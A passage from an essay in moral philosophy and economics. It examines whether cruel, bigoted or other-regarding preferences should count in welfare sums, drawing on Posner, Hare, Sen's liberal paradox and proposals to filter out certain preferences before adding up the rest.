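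Adding money often changes how people see an exchange. They may admire a woman who gives up a baby for adoption but be appalled if she accepts payment. Small differences also matter in ways that are hard to predict. Some places ban dwarf tossing, in which customers pay to throw a small person, often in a bar. Yet wife carrying, in which large men race over obstacles carrying small women, has a world championship, and the prize traditionally includes the woman's weight in beer.

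Roth's main lesson is that economists who design markets have to treat repugnance as a real constraint, much like a technical one. He helped set up exchanges in which two patients, each with an incompatible donor, swap donors. These exchanges have won acceptance because no money changes hands.

A government can learn from surveys and votes which arrangements people will tolerate and which features of a trade disturb them, but not whether the disturbed people are right. Roth's list of markets that are or were once repugnant includes both slavery and gay marriage. Most people would say that opinion used to be too tolerant of slavery, and many would say that it used to be too severe on gay marriage. To justify either judgment, we need a reason that doesn't depend on how many people felt disgust at the time.

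### Rights that a person may not sell

Roth also describes a case in which a court had to give such a reason. In the 1990s, some French towns banned dwarf tossing, and a man who made his living by being thrown went to court. He won at first, but in 1995 the French Council of State upheld the bans, ruling that the activity was an affront to human dignity. He then complained to the United Nations Human Rights Committee, arguing that there was no other work for dwarfs in France and that dignity consisted in having a job. The committee sided with France.

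He was an adult who understood his work and wanted to keep it. His employer and the customers gained from it, and the bans took away his income. The court could not object to the trade by adding up what these people would pay, so it appealed to dignity. Many people will think he understood his own dignity better than the judges did. But his reply was also a claim about dignity, and its truth could not be shown from the size of his wages.

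An economist might try to include dignity in the sum. Roth suggests that the committee in effect treated dignity as a public good, like clean air, that dwarf tossing reduces for everyone. Analysts could then ask what the rest of the public would pay to protect it. If a thousand of Rosa's neighbours would each pay $4 to stop her beating, their $4,000 would exceed the $3,000 surplus. But if there were only 700 neighbours, their total would be $2,800 and the standard would allow the beating. Rosa's treatment would then depend on how many people found the beating disgusting, just as the treatment of minorities depended on whether the people they offended were numerous enough to outbid them.

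Legal systems already limit the effect of consent. Katz, in *Choice, Consent, and Cycling*, points out that the law punishes some crimes that have no unwilling victim, and that courts will not order someone to perform a contract for personal services. He concludes that the Pareto principle, which recommends every Pareto improvement, is an unreliable guide to policy. A defender of Posner could answer that some of these laws are mistakes, but would then have to argue about which rights people should be free to sell, and the prices of those rights would not be enough to make the case.

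One could condemn Rosa's sale on several principles, and they lead to different conclusions. If the sale is wrong because of her bargaining position, the remedy is to give her the medicine or a better price, and a rich woman who sells the same beating for $200,000 is not wronged. If it is wrong because it insults her dignity, a higher price doesn't remove the insult. If her right not to be beaten is inalienable, meaning that she cannot give it up even if she wants to, the contract is void whoever she is and whatever he pays. The sadist's $8,000 and Rosa's $5,000 don't depend on which of these principles is true, or on whether any of them is.

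## Can a cruel preference be counted and then outweighed?

Anyone who condemns Rosa's sale by appealing to fairness, dignity or inalienable rights relies on a principle outside the sum of dollar values. Some people who favour counting every preference think they need no such principle. They expect cruel preferences to be outweighed nearly always, because victims care a great deal about not being hurt and most bystanders dislike cruelty too.

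### Offence as a counterweight

Cowen had said that economists should not count the preferences of the dead, many of whom would have wanted racist outcomes. Hanson then wrote on Overcoming Bias that anyone looking for good deals should include as many beings with wants as possible, even racists and slave-owners. He granted that many people would be morally offended if racists got their way, but he argued that the offended people's wants count too, and that enough offence will keep racists from getting much of what they want.

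Suppose a restaurant owner would pay $2,000 a year for permission to turn away black customers, and 50 black residents would each pay $30 a year to be able to eat there. The residents' total is $1,500, so excluding them passes the test by $500. Now suppose 200 people who never eat at the restaurant would each pay $5 a year to end the practice because it offends them. The total against exclusion rises to $2,500, and exclusion fails by $500. It fails only because the feelings of people who don't eat there are counted, since the residents' own total is less than the owner's.

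The owner and the 200 strangers both have external preferences, which are preferences about what other people get or do. Hanson discounts neither. When Caplan asked him about people who want to stop others from getting what they want, Hanson answered that this is still a want, and that we can weigh it like any other when we judge how good an outcome is.

In a real negotiation, however, offence matters only if the offended people pay. Like the well-off strangers who might have rescued a sadist's victim, each of the 200 has some reason to wait for the others to pay. The economist Eric Rasmusen (1997) describes the same difficulty among the neighbours of a polluting factory, and adds that a harm to outsiders can be purely a state of mind. An adviser could still include the strangers' offence in a calculation, but he would have to guess what they would pay for something none of them expects to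 buy.

### Hare's fanatic

The British philosopher R. M. Hare reached a similar conclusion by thinking about the word "ought". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he held that anyone who says a person ought to do something must accept the same judgement in every similar case, including cases where the speaker is the one who suffers.

In an example from Hare's *Freedom and Reason* (1963), with names added here, Alan owes money to Ben, Ben owes money to Colin, and the law allows creditors to put their debtors in prison. Ben can decide to imprison Alan without contradicting himself. But if Ben says he *ought* to, he accepts a principle under which Colin ought to imprison Ben. Few people in Ben's position would agree to that.

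Hare saw that a fanatic would agree. If Ben believed strongly enough that debtors deserve a hard time, he might accept prison for himself, and in 1963 Hare allowed that such a man could escape the argument. He later tried to fix this weakness, most fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981), which argues that anyone making a moral judgement has to treat the preferences of everyone affected as if they were his own. Ben's ideal then becomes one preference among others, weighted by how strongly people hold it and how many of them do. On this view, a man who would really rather go to prison than see debtors treated leniently is possible but improbable.

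Hare may well be right that intense fanatics are rare, although people do sometimes die for hateful causes. But several people with moderate feelings can together outweigh their victim. Suppose Alan's wish to stay out of prison has a strength of 100, and Ben's wish to see debtors punished has a strength of 30. Alan's wish prevails over Ben's alone, but if three other creditors feel as Ben does, their wishes together have a strength of 120, and Alan goes to prison. None of the four is a fanatic in Hare's sense, because each would rather see every debtor go free than go to prison himself.

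### Discouraging cruel tastes

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who teach law and economics at Harvard, also count every preference. In *Fairness Versus Welfare* (2003), they argue that governments should judge policies only by how they affect people's well-being, which includes anything a person values. They do not share Posner's standard, since they think wealth matters only through its effects on people's lives. Hoffman and O'Shea (2002), in *Can Law and Economics Be Both Practical and Principled?*, describe Kaplow and Shavell's position as satisfying preferences regardless of their content.

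In *Fairness versus Welfare*, Kaplow and Shavell answer people who want to ignore sadistic or bigoted preferences by arguing that we have instrumental reasons to discourage such tastes. Someone who enjoys hurting people is likely to hurt them, so a society that teaches children to be ashamed of cruelty will probably contain less suffering. On this account, our feeling that a sadist's pleasure should not count is a useful habit of mind but not a separate moral principle.

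Kaplow and Shavell also warn against taking every expressed preference at face value. After a terrible crime, a crowd may want to lynch the suspect in the name of justice, but the same people may deeply regret it once they have calmed down. An analyst who looked only at what they wanted at the time would misjudge what was good for them. This is sensible, but it gives no reason to discount the wishes of a crowd that would look back on the lynching with satisfaction.

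Instrumental reasons can also count against the wrong people. Suppose a million people hate the customs of a peaceful sect with 10,000 members, and the conflict will end only if one side's tastes change. It might be much cheaper to persuade the sect's children to give up its customs than to persuade a million people to stop hating them. Most of us think the hatred should give way because it is hatred, even if it is more expensive to change.

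Kaplow and Shavell count the wish to see people treated fairly as a taste, like a taste for art or fine wine, and regard its importance as an empirical matter. Hoffman and O'Shea cite psychological research suggesting that people sometimes prefer judges *not* to decide cases on economic grounds. A consistent analyst would have to count that preference too, and if it were strong enough, he might recommend that courts respect a victim's rights whatever the total. But the victim could then lose her rights if her neighbours' taste for them faded.

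### The choice of a scale

We need a common scale before we can say that one group's preferences outweigh another's. Hanson uses money and Hare uses the strength of preferences. Kaplow and Shavell say that the analyst must also judge how to combine different people's well-being, and they leave that judgement open.

We can write all of these approaches as a weighted sum:

T = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

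Here u₁ is the utility that the first person gains or loses from a proposal, w₁ is the weight we give to each unit of it, and so on for everyone else. The proposal passes if T is greater than zero.

Suppose a town is deciding whether to put a shoplifter in the stocks for an afternoon. He would lose 100 units of utility, and each onlooker would gain 1. An extra dollar is worth one unit to him, because he is poor, so he would pay about $100 to avoid the stocks. A dollar is worth only a tenth of a unit to each onlooker, so each would pay about $10 to watch. With n onlookers, the three most familiar scales give these results:

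| Scale | Weight on his units | Weight on each onlooker's units | Total | Onlookers needed to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 1 | 10 | 10n − 100 | 11 |
| Utility | 1 | 1 | n − 100 | 101 |
| One person, one vote | 1/100 | 1 | n − 1 | 2 |

Measured in utility, the crowd's enjoyment equals the victim's suffering at 100 onlookers and exceeds it at 101. By this standard, an act that would have been wrong with 99 onlookers is right with 101, even though the extra onlookers don't make the victim's humiliation any milder or anyone else in the crowd enjoy it any more.

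More generally, the onlookers outweigh him whenever n exceeds 100 times the ratio of his weight to theirs. To protect him from a million onlookers, we would have to give each unit of his utility at least 10,000 times the weight of theirs. However large we make the ratio, a big enough crowd will still outweigh him. Distributional weights would help this man only because he is poor.

Each set of weights expresses a moral principle. If we add up money, we give more weight to a unit of satisfaction when it goes to someone rich. If we add up utility, we give it the same weight whoever receives it. If we count votes, we treat people equally no matter how much each has at stake. We could know everybody's preferences and still not know which of these to choose.

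Hare thought he had avoided this choice because his method followed from the meaning of "ought". The philosopher Thomas Nagel, reviewing *Moral Thinking* in the London Review of Books, replied that Hare had "smuggled a moral intuition" into his analysis of moral language. The intuition is that I should not prefer my own lesser good to someone else's greater good. Nagel found it perfectly respectable, but pointed out that some people do not share it and that there is more than one way to combine preferences.

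The shoplifter's case shows what Nagel meant. If you had an equal chance of being any of the 102 people involved, you would have 101 chances of gaining 1 unit and one chance of losing 100, for an average gain of about a hundredth of a unit. Someone who cares only about the average would accept those odds. Someone else might refuse to risk an afternoon in the stocks for such a small pleasure, and might say that a society should look first at how badly its worst-off member fares. On that principle, no number of onlookers could justify putting the shoplifter in the stocks. Both people can imagine every position equally vividly and still disagree.

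Kaplow and Shavell once remarked that their framework does not formally rule out giving less to a person because her preferences are objectionable, though they thought the spirit of their arguments was against many such principles. An analyst who gave less to people because their preferences were cruel would, in effect, be excluding those preferences.

### Where do the numbers come from?

Even if everybody agreed to add up utility, someone would have to find out that the shoplifter loses 100 units and an onlooker gains 1. We can learn something from how a person gambles. Suppose the shoplifter thinks that losing his umbrella is exactly as bad as a 1 in 100 chance of the stocks. Then the stocks are about 100 times as bad for him as losing the umbrella. Suppose also that an onlooker would enjoy the spectacle about as much as he would mind losing his own umbrella. The ratio between the shoplifter's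 loss and the onlooker's gain is 100 to 1 only if umbrellas matter equally to both men. Their choices can't show whether this is true, because we could multiply all of the onlooker's numbers by 1,000 and he would still make exactly the same choices.

Some theorists propose scoring each person's best possible outcome as 1 and their worst as 0. The scores can then be added, but only because we have decided that the distance between best and worst matters equally for everyone. This idea of equality is attractive and may be right, but we can't establish it by measuring people.

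The strength of preferences is also hard to compare, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. If I feel a strong urge to do something but never do it, and you do it without feeling any urge, it may be impossible to say which of us wants it more. This matters for offence, because people can feel strongly about distant matters without being willing to act. Money is easier to measure, as Posner says, but measuring feelings in money makes rich people's feelings look stronger.

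It is also unclear whether the age of a preference should matter. If a wish counts twice as much when two people hold it for a day as when one person does, it seems arbitrary not to double its weight when one person holds it for two days. The Encyclopedia calls this result curious, because a person's long-held preference could then override what they want now. Counting duration would also give an old feud more weight than a new friendship.

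### When the offended are on the other side

Hanson's counterweight protects victims only if the offended people side with them. In the restaurant example, 200 strangers disliked the owner's racism. If 200 strangers in another town would each pay $5 to keep the restaurant white, and nobody else minds, the owner and his supporters would pay $3,000 in total. The 50 customers would still pay only $1,500, so the same calculation favours exclusion. Offence at racism therefore protects people best in towns with few racists, though they need less protection there.

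Posner saw this problem. In his example of a law against homosexual acts, described earlier, many people's mild distress can add up to more than a few people's freedom. In *Overcoming Law*, he asked whether the utility people get from repressing others should count equally with the utility of those they repress. In a passage that Bradley quotes, he admitted that discounting the repressors' utility would carry him "outside the boundaries of economics", even if the subject were defined generously. Elsewhere in the book, he said that it would take him into moral and political philosophy.

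Bradley thinks the economist makes the mistake earlier, by treating a person's choice and a stranger's revulsion at it as amounts of the same thing. Bradley argues that the economist cannot then reason his way out of the mistake. This is a little too strong, since the economist can always borrow a reason from moral philosophy, as Posner recognised. But Posner's admission matters because he had hoped to judge laws by a standard that did not need help from moral philosophy.

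A commenter on Hanson's post was more hopeful, expecting freedom to win in most cases because people usually care much more about what they do in their own homes than outsiders do, and because policing private behaviour is expensive. The commenter also suggested that offended people could often solve the problem most easily by thinking about it less. This is good advice for someone who worries about his neighbours' sex lives, but it applies equally to someone who worries about racism or cruelty. If the 200 strangers in the first town stop thinking about the restaurant, the owner is free to turn his customers away.

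### Two readers and one book

The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proved that this conflict between liberty and other people's preferences is not just a matter of unlucky numbers. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, started from the thought that some choices should be yours alone. If you want pink walls, or want to sleep on your belly, it should not matter that a majority is "nosey enough", as Sen put it, to want something else. He then asked for a method of ranking outcomes that meets three conditions:

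- It works whatever preferences people happen to have.
- If everyone prefers one outcome to another, it ranks that outcome higher. This is a weak form of the Pareto principle.
- At least two people each have at least one pair of outcomes that they can rank for the whole society, because the choice between them is their own business. Sen called this minimal liberalism.

No method can meet all three and always identify a best outcome. Sen's example has one copy of D. H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, whom later writers call Prude and Lewd. They rank the three outcomes as follows:

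| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

A passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) explains these rankings. Prude thinks the book is less dangerous in his own hands than in Lewd's. Lewd would enjoy the book, but he would enjoy corrupting Prude even more.

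The proof takes three steps. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's own business, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it". Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's business, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the Pareto principle puts "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it". Putting these together gives a circle:

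Prude reads > Lewd reads > nobody reads > Prude reads

Whichever outcome we choose, another one ranks higher.

The same thing can happen when the two people's rights have no outcome in common. Suppose Prude has the right to decide how x and y are ranked, and Lewd has the right to decide how z and w are ranked. Let Prude's order, from best to worst, be w, x, y, z, and let Lewd's be y, z, w, x. Prude's right puts x above y, and Lewd's puts z above w. Both prefer y to z and w to x, so the result is another circle, x > y > z > w > x. If both men had a right over the same pair, they could disagree about it, and society could not follow both.

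Someone who adds up dollars never gets a circle, because numbers always have an order. Suppose Prude would pay $10 to avoid reading the book and $30 to stop Lewd from reading it, while Lewd would pay $10 to read it himself and $25 to have Prude read it. Compared with nobody reading it, the values are:

| Outcome | Prude | Lewd | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Prude reads | −$10 | $25 | $15 |
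| Lewd reads | −$30 | $10 | −$20 |

The total is highest when Prude reads a book he doesn't want to read and Lewd, who wants to read it, doesn't. Ranking the outcomes by their sums avoids the circle by overriding Prude's preference about his own reading.

A different scale would not solve the problem. Any sum that counts all preferences and gives each person's utility a fixed positive weight satisfies the Pareto principle, because an outcome that everyone prefers must have a higher total. We can also calculate such a sum whatever people prefer. Because it meets two of Sen's conditions and always produces a ranking, it cannot meet the third, which guarantees at least two people one protected choice each.

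### Ways out of the circle

The most natural response is to let the two men make a deal. If each does as he likes with his own reading, Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it. Both would be happier if Prude read it instead, so they could sign a contract in which Prude agrees to read it and Lewd agrees not to. Both would sign freely, so it is hard to see why a liberal should object. But once they had signed, Prude would be tempted to turn the pages without reading, and Lewd to find another copy. Sen worried that enforcing such contracts would invade people's private lives. The deal also requires both men to actually consent, whereas the Pareto principle ranks Prude's reading above Lewd's even if they have never spoken.

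Another way out is to change what a right is. Erasmo's *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* traces the debate between Sen and his critics, including the economist James Buchanan, from the 1970s to the 1990s. Buchanan thought that a right gives a person control over his own acts, not the power to rank whole states of society. Prude and Lewd would each control their own reading. Nozick had similarly argued that a social ranking applies only to the choices that rights leave open. This removes the circle, but it would not satisfy someone who hoped to count every preference without a theory of rights.

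One could also drop the first condition and assume that people have no strong preferences about each other's reading. If Prude and Lewd each cared only about his own, there would be no conflict. In many places people do mind their own business, so this assumption may often be reasonable. But it has limits. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, by the philosopher Christian List, compares Sen's idea of liberty with Philip Pettit's republican one, which holds that a person is not really free if his freedom depends on other people's goodwill. List argues that republicans cannot easily escape the paradox by restricting which preferences people may have. A republican wants a man with tolerant neighbours to be safe even if they change their minds.

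According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that the paradox can arise even when a theory of rights allows for people describing the same event in different ways. Some had hoped that allowing for this would weaken the paradox.

Sen was most willing to give up the Pareto principle. He thought that the reasons behind a preference matter, and that even a preference everyone shares may not deserve to decide the outcome if it comes from meddling. A classical liberal writing on Econlib thought he was laying "a depth charge under classical liberalism". But one can just as well keep the liberalism and conclude that some preferences should not count, which would mean no longer counting every preference and relying on the cruel ones to be outweighed.

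### Could counting support a firm rule?

Hare's further reply, in *Moral Thinking*, comes closer to protecting the victim. He distinguished two levels of thought. At the critical level, we weigh everyone's preferences with full information and plenty of time. At the intuitive level, where we spend most of our time, we follow simple principles such as "never execute an innocent person". Hare thought critical thinking would recommend holding such principles firmly, because real people are ignorant, hurried and good at deceiving themselves. Suppose an American sheriff could prevent a mass lynching by executing one suspect. A sheriff who is ready to kill whenever the total seems to favour it will sometimes get the total wrong.

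Someone who believes in counting cruel preferences still has a good reason to oppose putting a shoplifter in the stocks. Councillors who enjoy the spectacle will probably underestimate how much the shoplifter suffers, and a town that allows the stocks once may find it easier to allow something worse. Forbidding public humiliation altogether may therefore satisfy preferences better overall in the long run than weighing them in each case.

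Bernard Williams, a former pupil of Hare's, doubted that anyone could think at both levels at once. Someone who sees the shoplifter as a person he must not humiliate sees the situation differently from someone who thinks this attitude is a useful way to maximise preference satisfaction. Hare compared the two levels to a general who keeps in mind both the details of a battle and the aim of winning it. The comparison works well for rules of thumb, which a general drops when they stop helping him win. But the shoplifter needs a rule that the council would keep even when breaking it would satisfy more preferences. If 5,000 people came to watch, and the councillors were calm, well informed and sure of their figures, Hare's critical thinker would have no objection left to the stocks.

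Hanson, Hare, and Kaplow and Shavell give good reasons to expect that cruel preferences will usually lose, at least where most people dislike cruelty. But this is a prediction about totals, and it could be right in nearly every case and still be wrong in this man's if enough people wanted to watch.

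## Which preferences could be left out, and on what ground?

The councillors who weigh a crowd's enjoyment against a shoplifter's humiliation could simply refuse to count the enjoyment. Removing or correcting some preferences before adding up the rest is known as preference laundering. In the formula for total value, it gives each person's value a multiplier f, which is 1 if the preference behind it counts and 0 if it doesn't:

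W(x) = f₁v₁(x) + f₂v₂(x) + … + fₙvₙ(x)

Six proposals differ on which preferences should get a zero and why, and a single case helps to compare them. Nina, from the discussion of budgets, could pay at most $3,000 to avoid a beating. Victor would pay $10,000 to give her one. He knows how much it will hurt and how long she will take to recover, he has thought about it calmly for a year, and he doesn't wish he were different. The beating adds $7,000 to total value if his offer counts and reduces it by $3,000 if it doesn't.

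### Harsanyi and the limits of goodwill

The economist John Harsanyi was a utilitarian who measured utility by preferences. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977; reprinted in Sen and Williams, *Utilitarianism and beyond*, 1982), he said that we must exclude antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, from social utility.

Harsanyi excluded hostile preferences because he thought our duties to other people come from goodwill and sympathy. If I wish Victor well, I have a reason to help him find a job or a doctor, but no amount of goodwill towards him can oblige me to help him hurt Nina out of malice. On Harsanyi's view, Victor still belongs to the moral community, and his wish for a good dinner counts as much as anyone's. Only his hostile preferences are left out.

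This filter removes Victor's $10,000, the offer from the man who wanted a hedge cut down because he hated his neighbour, and the enjoyment of anyone who watches the shoplifter out of spite. But because it depends on motive, it leaves in the preferences of people who do terrible things without ill will. Caplan's Hannibal may have nothing against the orphans and simply like the taste. If a film company would make $4,000 from a recording of Nina's beating, its wish for profit isn't malicious either. With Victor's offer removed and the company's $4,000 counted, the beating still adds $1,000 to total value.

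The filter also removes some hostile feelings that seem to deserve to count. A woman whose attacker was never tried may resent him and want him punished. A farm worker may envy a landlord whose family stole the worker's land. Harsanyi could reply that these people want justice, and that he didn't mean to exclude feelings like theirs. But to separate justified from unjustified resentment, he would need to know what justice requires, and he couldn't learn that from how strongly anyone feels.

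Excluding a cruel preference removes a reason for the beating without supplying a reason against it. If Nina had no money, she could offer nothing, and without Victor's offer the total would be zero. Someone who judged by what people would pay would then have no reason to prefer that she be left alone. As before, she is safer if we measure her loss by what she would demand in return for accepting the beating, but that assumes she starts with the right to refuse.

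Harsanyi's exclusion is also hard to reconcile with his best-known argument for utilitarianism, which imagines a chooser with an equal chance of being anyone, as in the shoplifter's case. He thought a rational chooser would pick the society with the highest average utility. If Victor gains 100 units from the beating and Nina loses 60, the average gain is 20, so the chooser would pick the society with the beating unless Victor's pleasure is set aside before calculating. The argument from equal chances gives no reason to set it aside, so the exclusion has to rest on goodwill alone.

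### Dworkin and double counting

Dworkin proposed a wider filter in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He would leave out external preferences and count only personal ones, which are about what one gets or does oneself. He thought a government must treat everyone with equal concern and respect. If it counts external preferences, what a person receives will depend partly on whether other people admire or despise him.

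In one of Dworkin's examples, a town is choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. 40 people want to swim and 50 want to see plays. Another 20 never swim, but want the swimmers to have a pool because they admire athletes. The pool wins by 60 to 50 if the town counts everyone, but the theatre wins by 50 to 40 if it counts only personal preferences. Dworkin called the larger count for the pool a form of double counting, because the swimmers benefit from both their own preferences and their admirers'.

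The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart disagreed in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979), reprinted in Nino's anthology *Rights* (1992). Hart wrote that counting a Brahmin's preference twice and an Untouchable's once would be an example of real double counting. In the pool example, everyone has one vote, including the 20 admirers, who would count for less than their neighbours if the town ignored them. Hart seems right, because the swimmers are lucky to have friends but don't get extra votes by having them.

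Hart also found the consequences of Dworkin's theory strange. Since nobody can reliably sort votes by motive, Dworkin wanted legal rights to protect the particular liberties that external preferences were likely to defeat. But if prejudice against homosexuals faded, so would this reason for saying they had a right to live as they liked. The argument also gives no protection against a tyrant who cares about neither votes nor welfare. Hart allowed that Dworkin could accept these limits, because Western democracies still contained plenty of prejudice for these rights to guard against.

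The line between the two kinds of preference is hard to draw. In the examples Hart discusses in Nino's anthology, a white applicant wants a law school to reject black applicants to improve his own chances. This counts as a personal preference, however unpleasant. Another white student wants to study only among white people. That sounds personal too, but it depends on his prejudice, so Dworkin called it "parasitic" on an external preference and left it out. Victor's wish is probably parasitic in the same way, because he wants to do something himself but would lose interest if Nina felt no pain.

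If an analyst decided instead that Victor's wish was personal, the filter would make Nina worse off. Suppose her sister would pay $8,000 to keep her safe. With every offer counted, the beating fails by $1,000, because Victor's $10,000 is less than Nina's $3,000 plus her sister's $8,000. But the sister's wish is clearly external, since it concerns what happens to someone else. If the analyst removes it and keeps Victor's, the beating passes by $7,000.

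### Could a neutral standard count a Nazi's preference?

Dworkin later made his case without relying on double counting. A Nazi might want Jewish people's preferences to count for less just because they are Jewish. Dworkin argued that anyone who counts all preferences equally must think the Nazi is wrong, and so cannot treat his view as one more preference to satisfy, because that would help to bring about the inequality that the standard rules out. The same problem arises with affection. If many people are fond of Sarah and want her preferences to count twice, a planner who obliged them would no longer be counting everybody equally.

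A utilitarian can reply that counting a wish doesn't mean agreeing with it. The Nazi's wish has the same weight as a Jewish neighbour's wish of equal strength, and the Nazi prevails only if he has enough support. Hart had similarly argued that a majority need not regard the people it outvotes as inferior, since they may have lost only because there were too few of them.

A chess club with one vote per member faces a comparable problem if somebody proposes taking the vote away from half the members. The club can vote on this under its existing rule without contradicting itself, but if the motion passes, the rule is gone. Many clubs would refuse to put such a motion to a vote. Dworkin's argument is a good reason to treat preferences similarly, by leaving out preferences against counting everyone equally. But this supports a narrower filter than the one he started with, because it excludes only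 wishes about how much people should count, and most external preferences are about other things.

Victor's preference includes no opinion about how much Nina should count. He may believe that her preferences matter just as much as his own, and point out that he offered $7,000 more than she did. The argument about the Nazi therefore gives no reason to exclude his preference.

### What happens to kindness?

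Dworkin's filter removes kind preferences along with hateful ones. Harsanyi's original exclusions did not cover kind preferences, but he later moved towards excluding external preferences in general, a change associated with his essay *Problems with act-utilitarianism and with malevolent preferences* (1988).

In *Harry Potter and the Welfare of the Willfully Blinded*, Bierbrauer illustrates the change with an example. Albus has to divide a cake between two boys, kind Harry and envious Draco. Harry is pleased when Draco gets cake, and Draco is annoyed when Harry does. To maximise the sum of their utilities, Albus should give Draco more than half, which punishes Harry for his kindness and rewards Draco for his envy.

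Some invented numbers show how much each feeling contributes. Suppose the cake has 100 slices, and a boy who eats a certain number of slices gets utility equal to the square root of that number. Harry also gains a third as much utility as Draco gets from eating, and Draco loses a third as much as Harry gets from eating. If h is Harry's share and d is Draco's, the total is:

(1 − ⅓)√h + (1 + ⅓)√d

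The total is highest when √d ÷ √h equals 4/3 divided by 2/3, which is 2, so Draco should get four times as much cake as Harry.

| Feelings that Albus counts | Harry's slices | Draco's slices |
|---|---|---|
| Kindness and envy | 20 | 80 |
| Kindness only | 36 | 64 |
| Neither | 50 | 50 |

Removing envy, as Harsanyi first proposed, still leaves Harry 14 slices short of half. He gets an equal share only if Albus ignores his kindness too. Ng likewise argues that social evaluation should ignore pure concern for other people's welfare, whether kind or malicious, because counting it means counting the same welfare more than once. But he means only concern that goes beyond its effect on a person's own feelings. If Victor enjoys the beating, his enjoyment is part of his own welfare, and Ng's argument gives no reason to leave it out.

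Ignoring kindness would undermine some arguments about tax policy. Bierbrauer notes that many economists' conclusions about taxing inheritance depend on how much parents care about their children. In one well-known analysis, the government should subsidise bequests because a bequest benefits both the parent who gives it and the child who receives it. If the analyst ignores parents' concern for their children, that argument no longer holds.

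Worse, in a sum of dollars the filter can exclude a person's welfare entirely. The argument about counting the same welfare twice assumes that the child's own welfare is already in the total. That is true of a sum of utilities, but a small child has no money to bid. When the poor family in Posner's example bids $20,000 for pituitary extract, the whole bid comes from the parents' wish that their child should grow. Leaving out that wish on the ground that the child already counts would reduce the bid to zero and leave nothing in the total for the child.

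### Goodin and second thoughts

The philosopher Robert Goodin popularised the term "laundering" for leaving out certain preferences. Bierbrauer explains that Goodin was concerned with perverse and sadistic preferences, and thought that an analyst could often set them aside without paternalism. People's choices may express a temptation or a passing mood that, on reflection, they don't want anyone to act on. The analyst can then count what they really want instead.

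Draco might envy Harry and be ashamed of his envy. If he would rather Albus ignored it, Albus doesn't disrespect him by ignoring it. Sen's prude, who minded what Lewd was reading, might also want his objection ignored. Bierbrauer observes that a liberal prude would admit to being annoyed by another man's reading, but wouldn't want his annoyance to count as a reason for censorship.

Such laundering may also remove preferences that people would stand by. Economists have studied taxes meant to help smokers who want to quit but lack the willpower. Bierbrauer describes a model in which the tax can benefit everybody, because it helps heavy smokers with self-control and the revenue compensates light smokers. This result holds only if the heaviest smokers have the weakest self-control. The tax harms people who smoke heavily because they like smoking, even after thinking about it. An analyst who sees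 only how much each person smokes cannot tell which smokers would disown the habit.

This filter would not exclude Victor's preference, because he has already reflected on it and has no wish to change. Nor would it exclude an illiberal prude's, since he wants his annoyance to count. Someone who shares Goodin's view might answer that Victor could never defend his wish in public, and that having to give reasons to other people would make him drop it. He might well keep quiet about it at a town meeting, but that would show only that he knew what his neighbours thought of cruelty, and he would still want to beat Nina afterwards.

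It is also unclear why a person's second thoughts should replace his first ones. If a preference is a ranking that takes in everything a person cares about, as economists say, Draco's ranking already reflects both his envy and his shame. Perhaps he would pay $5 to take cake from Harry if he felt no shame, and his shame reduces this to $2. Albus can then count the $2, or he can let Draco's shame override his envy and count nothing. Most of us would find the second choice attractive, though partly because we think envy is shameful. If Draco were ashamed of his generosity, we would be less willing to leave out his generous preferences.

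### Would a well-informed sadist change his mind?

Another filter, which Fumagalli also favours, is to count only informed preferences, the ones people would have if they knew and considered the relevant facts. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, although medicine A would cure him and B would do nothing. Harsanyi would count Ron's informed preference for A, because Ron wants B only in the mistaken belief that it would cure him. He also discards "spurious" preferences, such as a compulsive hand-washer's wish to wash again, or a taste somebody pretends to have because it is fashionable.

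Leaving out preferences that rest on false beliefs would exclude many of the cruel ones, because people often hate others for things that are not true. Suppose 1,000 villagers would each pay $50 to drive out a family that they think spreads disease. Once they learned that the family was healthy, most of them might offer nothing, and the total would fall from $50,000 to a few hundred dollars from villagers who wanted the family gone for other reasons.

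The filter may also remove choices that people are entitled to make, because an analyst has to guess what they would want in circumstances that never arise. Harsanyi tried to prevent abuse of the filter by relying on each person's own considered judgement. If a drug addict decides after careful thought that he would be better off keeping his habit, Harsanyi accepts that as his informed preference. Harsanyi also mentions Freud, who refused strong painkillers while dying of a painful illness because he wanted to think clearly.

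Harsanyi relied on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory, in which we learn how strongly people want things from the gambles they would accept, but he set aside decisions made rashly or in strong excitement. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, thought this made Harsanyi's theory inconsistent and a possible threat to liberty. The worry about liberty seems reasonable, since an official who can disregard any choice he considers rash can disregard most choices he dislikes. The charge of inconsistency is less convincing, because we can use choices as evidence of what people want and still treat some of them as poor evidence.

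Victor believes nothing false about Nina or about beatings. A defender might say that he lacks one kind of information, since he doesn't know what her terror feels like. If he felt it for an hour, perhaps he would be horrified and give up the idea. This would probably stop some cruel people, who can hurt others only by not thinking about what they are doing. But Victor is paying for her terror, and knowing more about it might raise his offer. A defender who insists that nobody fully informed could still want this is using "informed" to mean "decent".

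### Whose life does the preference concern?

The legal scholars Matthew Adler and Eric Posner count a person's preferences only if they bear on that person's own welfare. They defend cost-benefit analysis as a way for governments to find out which projects make people better off. On their view, what someone would pay out of concern for something outside their own life doesn't measure a benefit to them, so it doesn't belong in the total.

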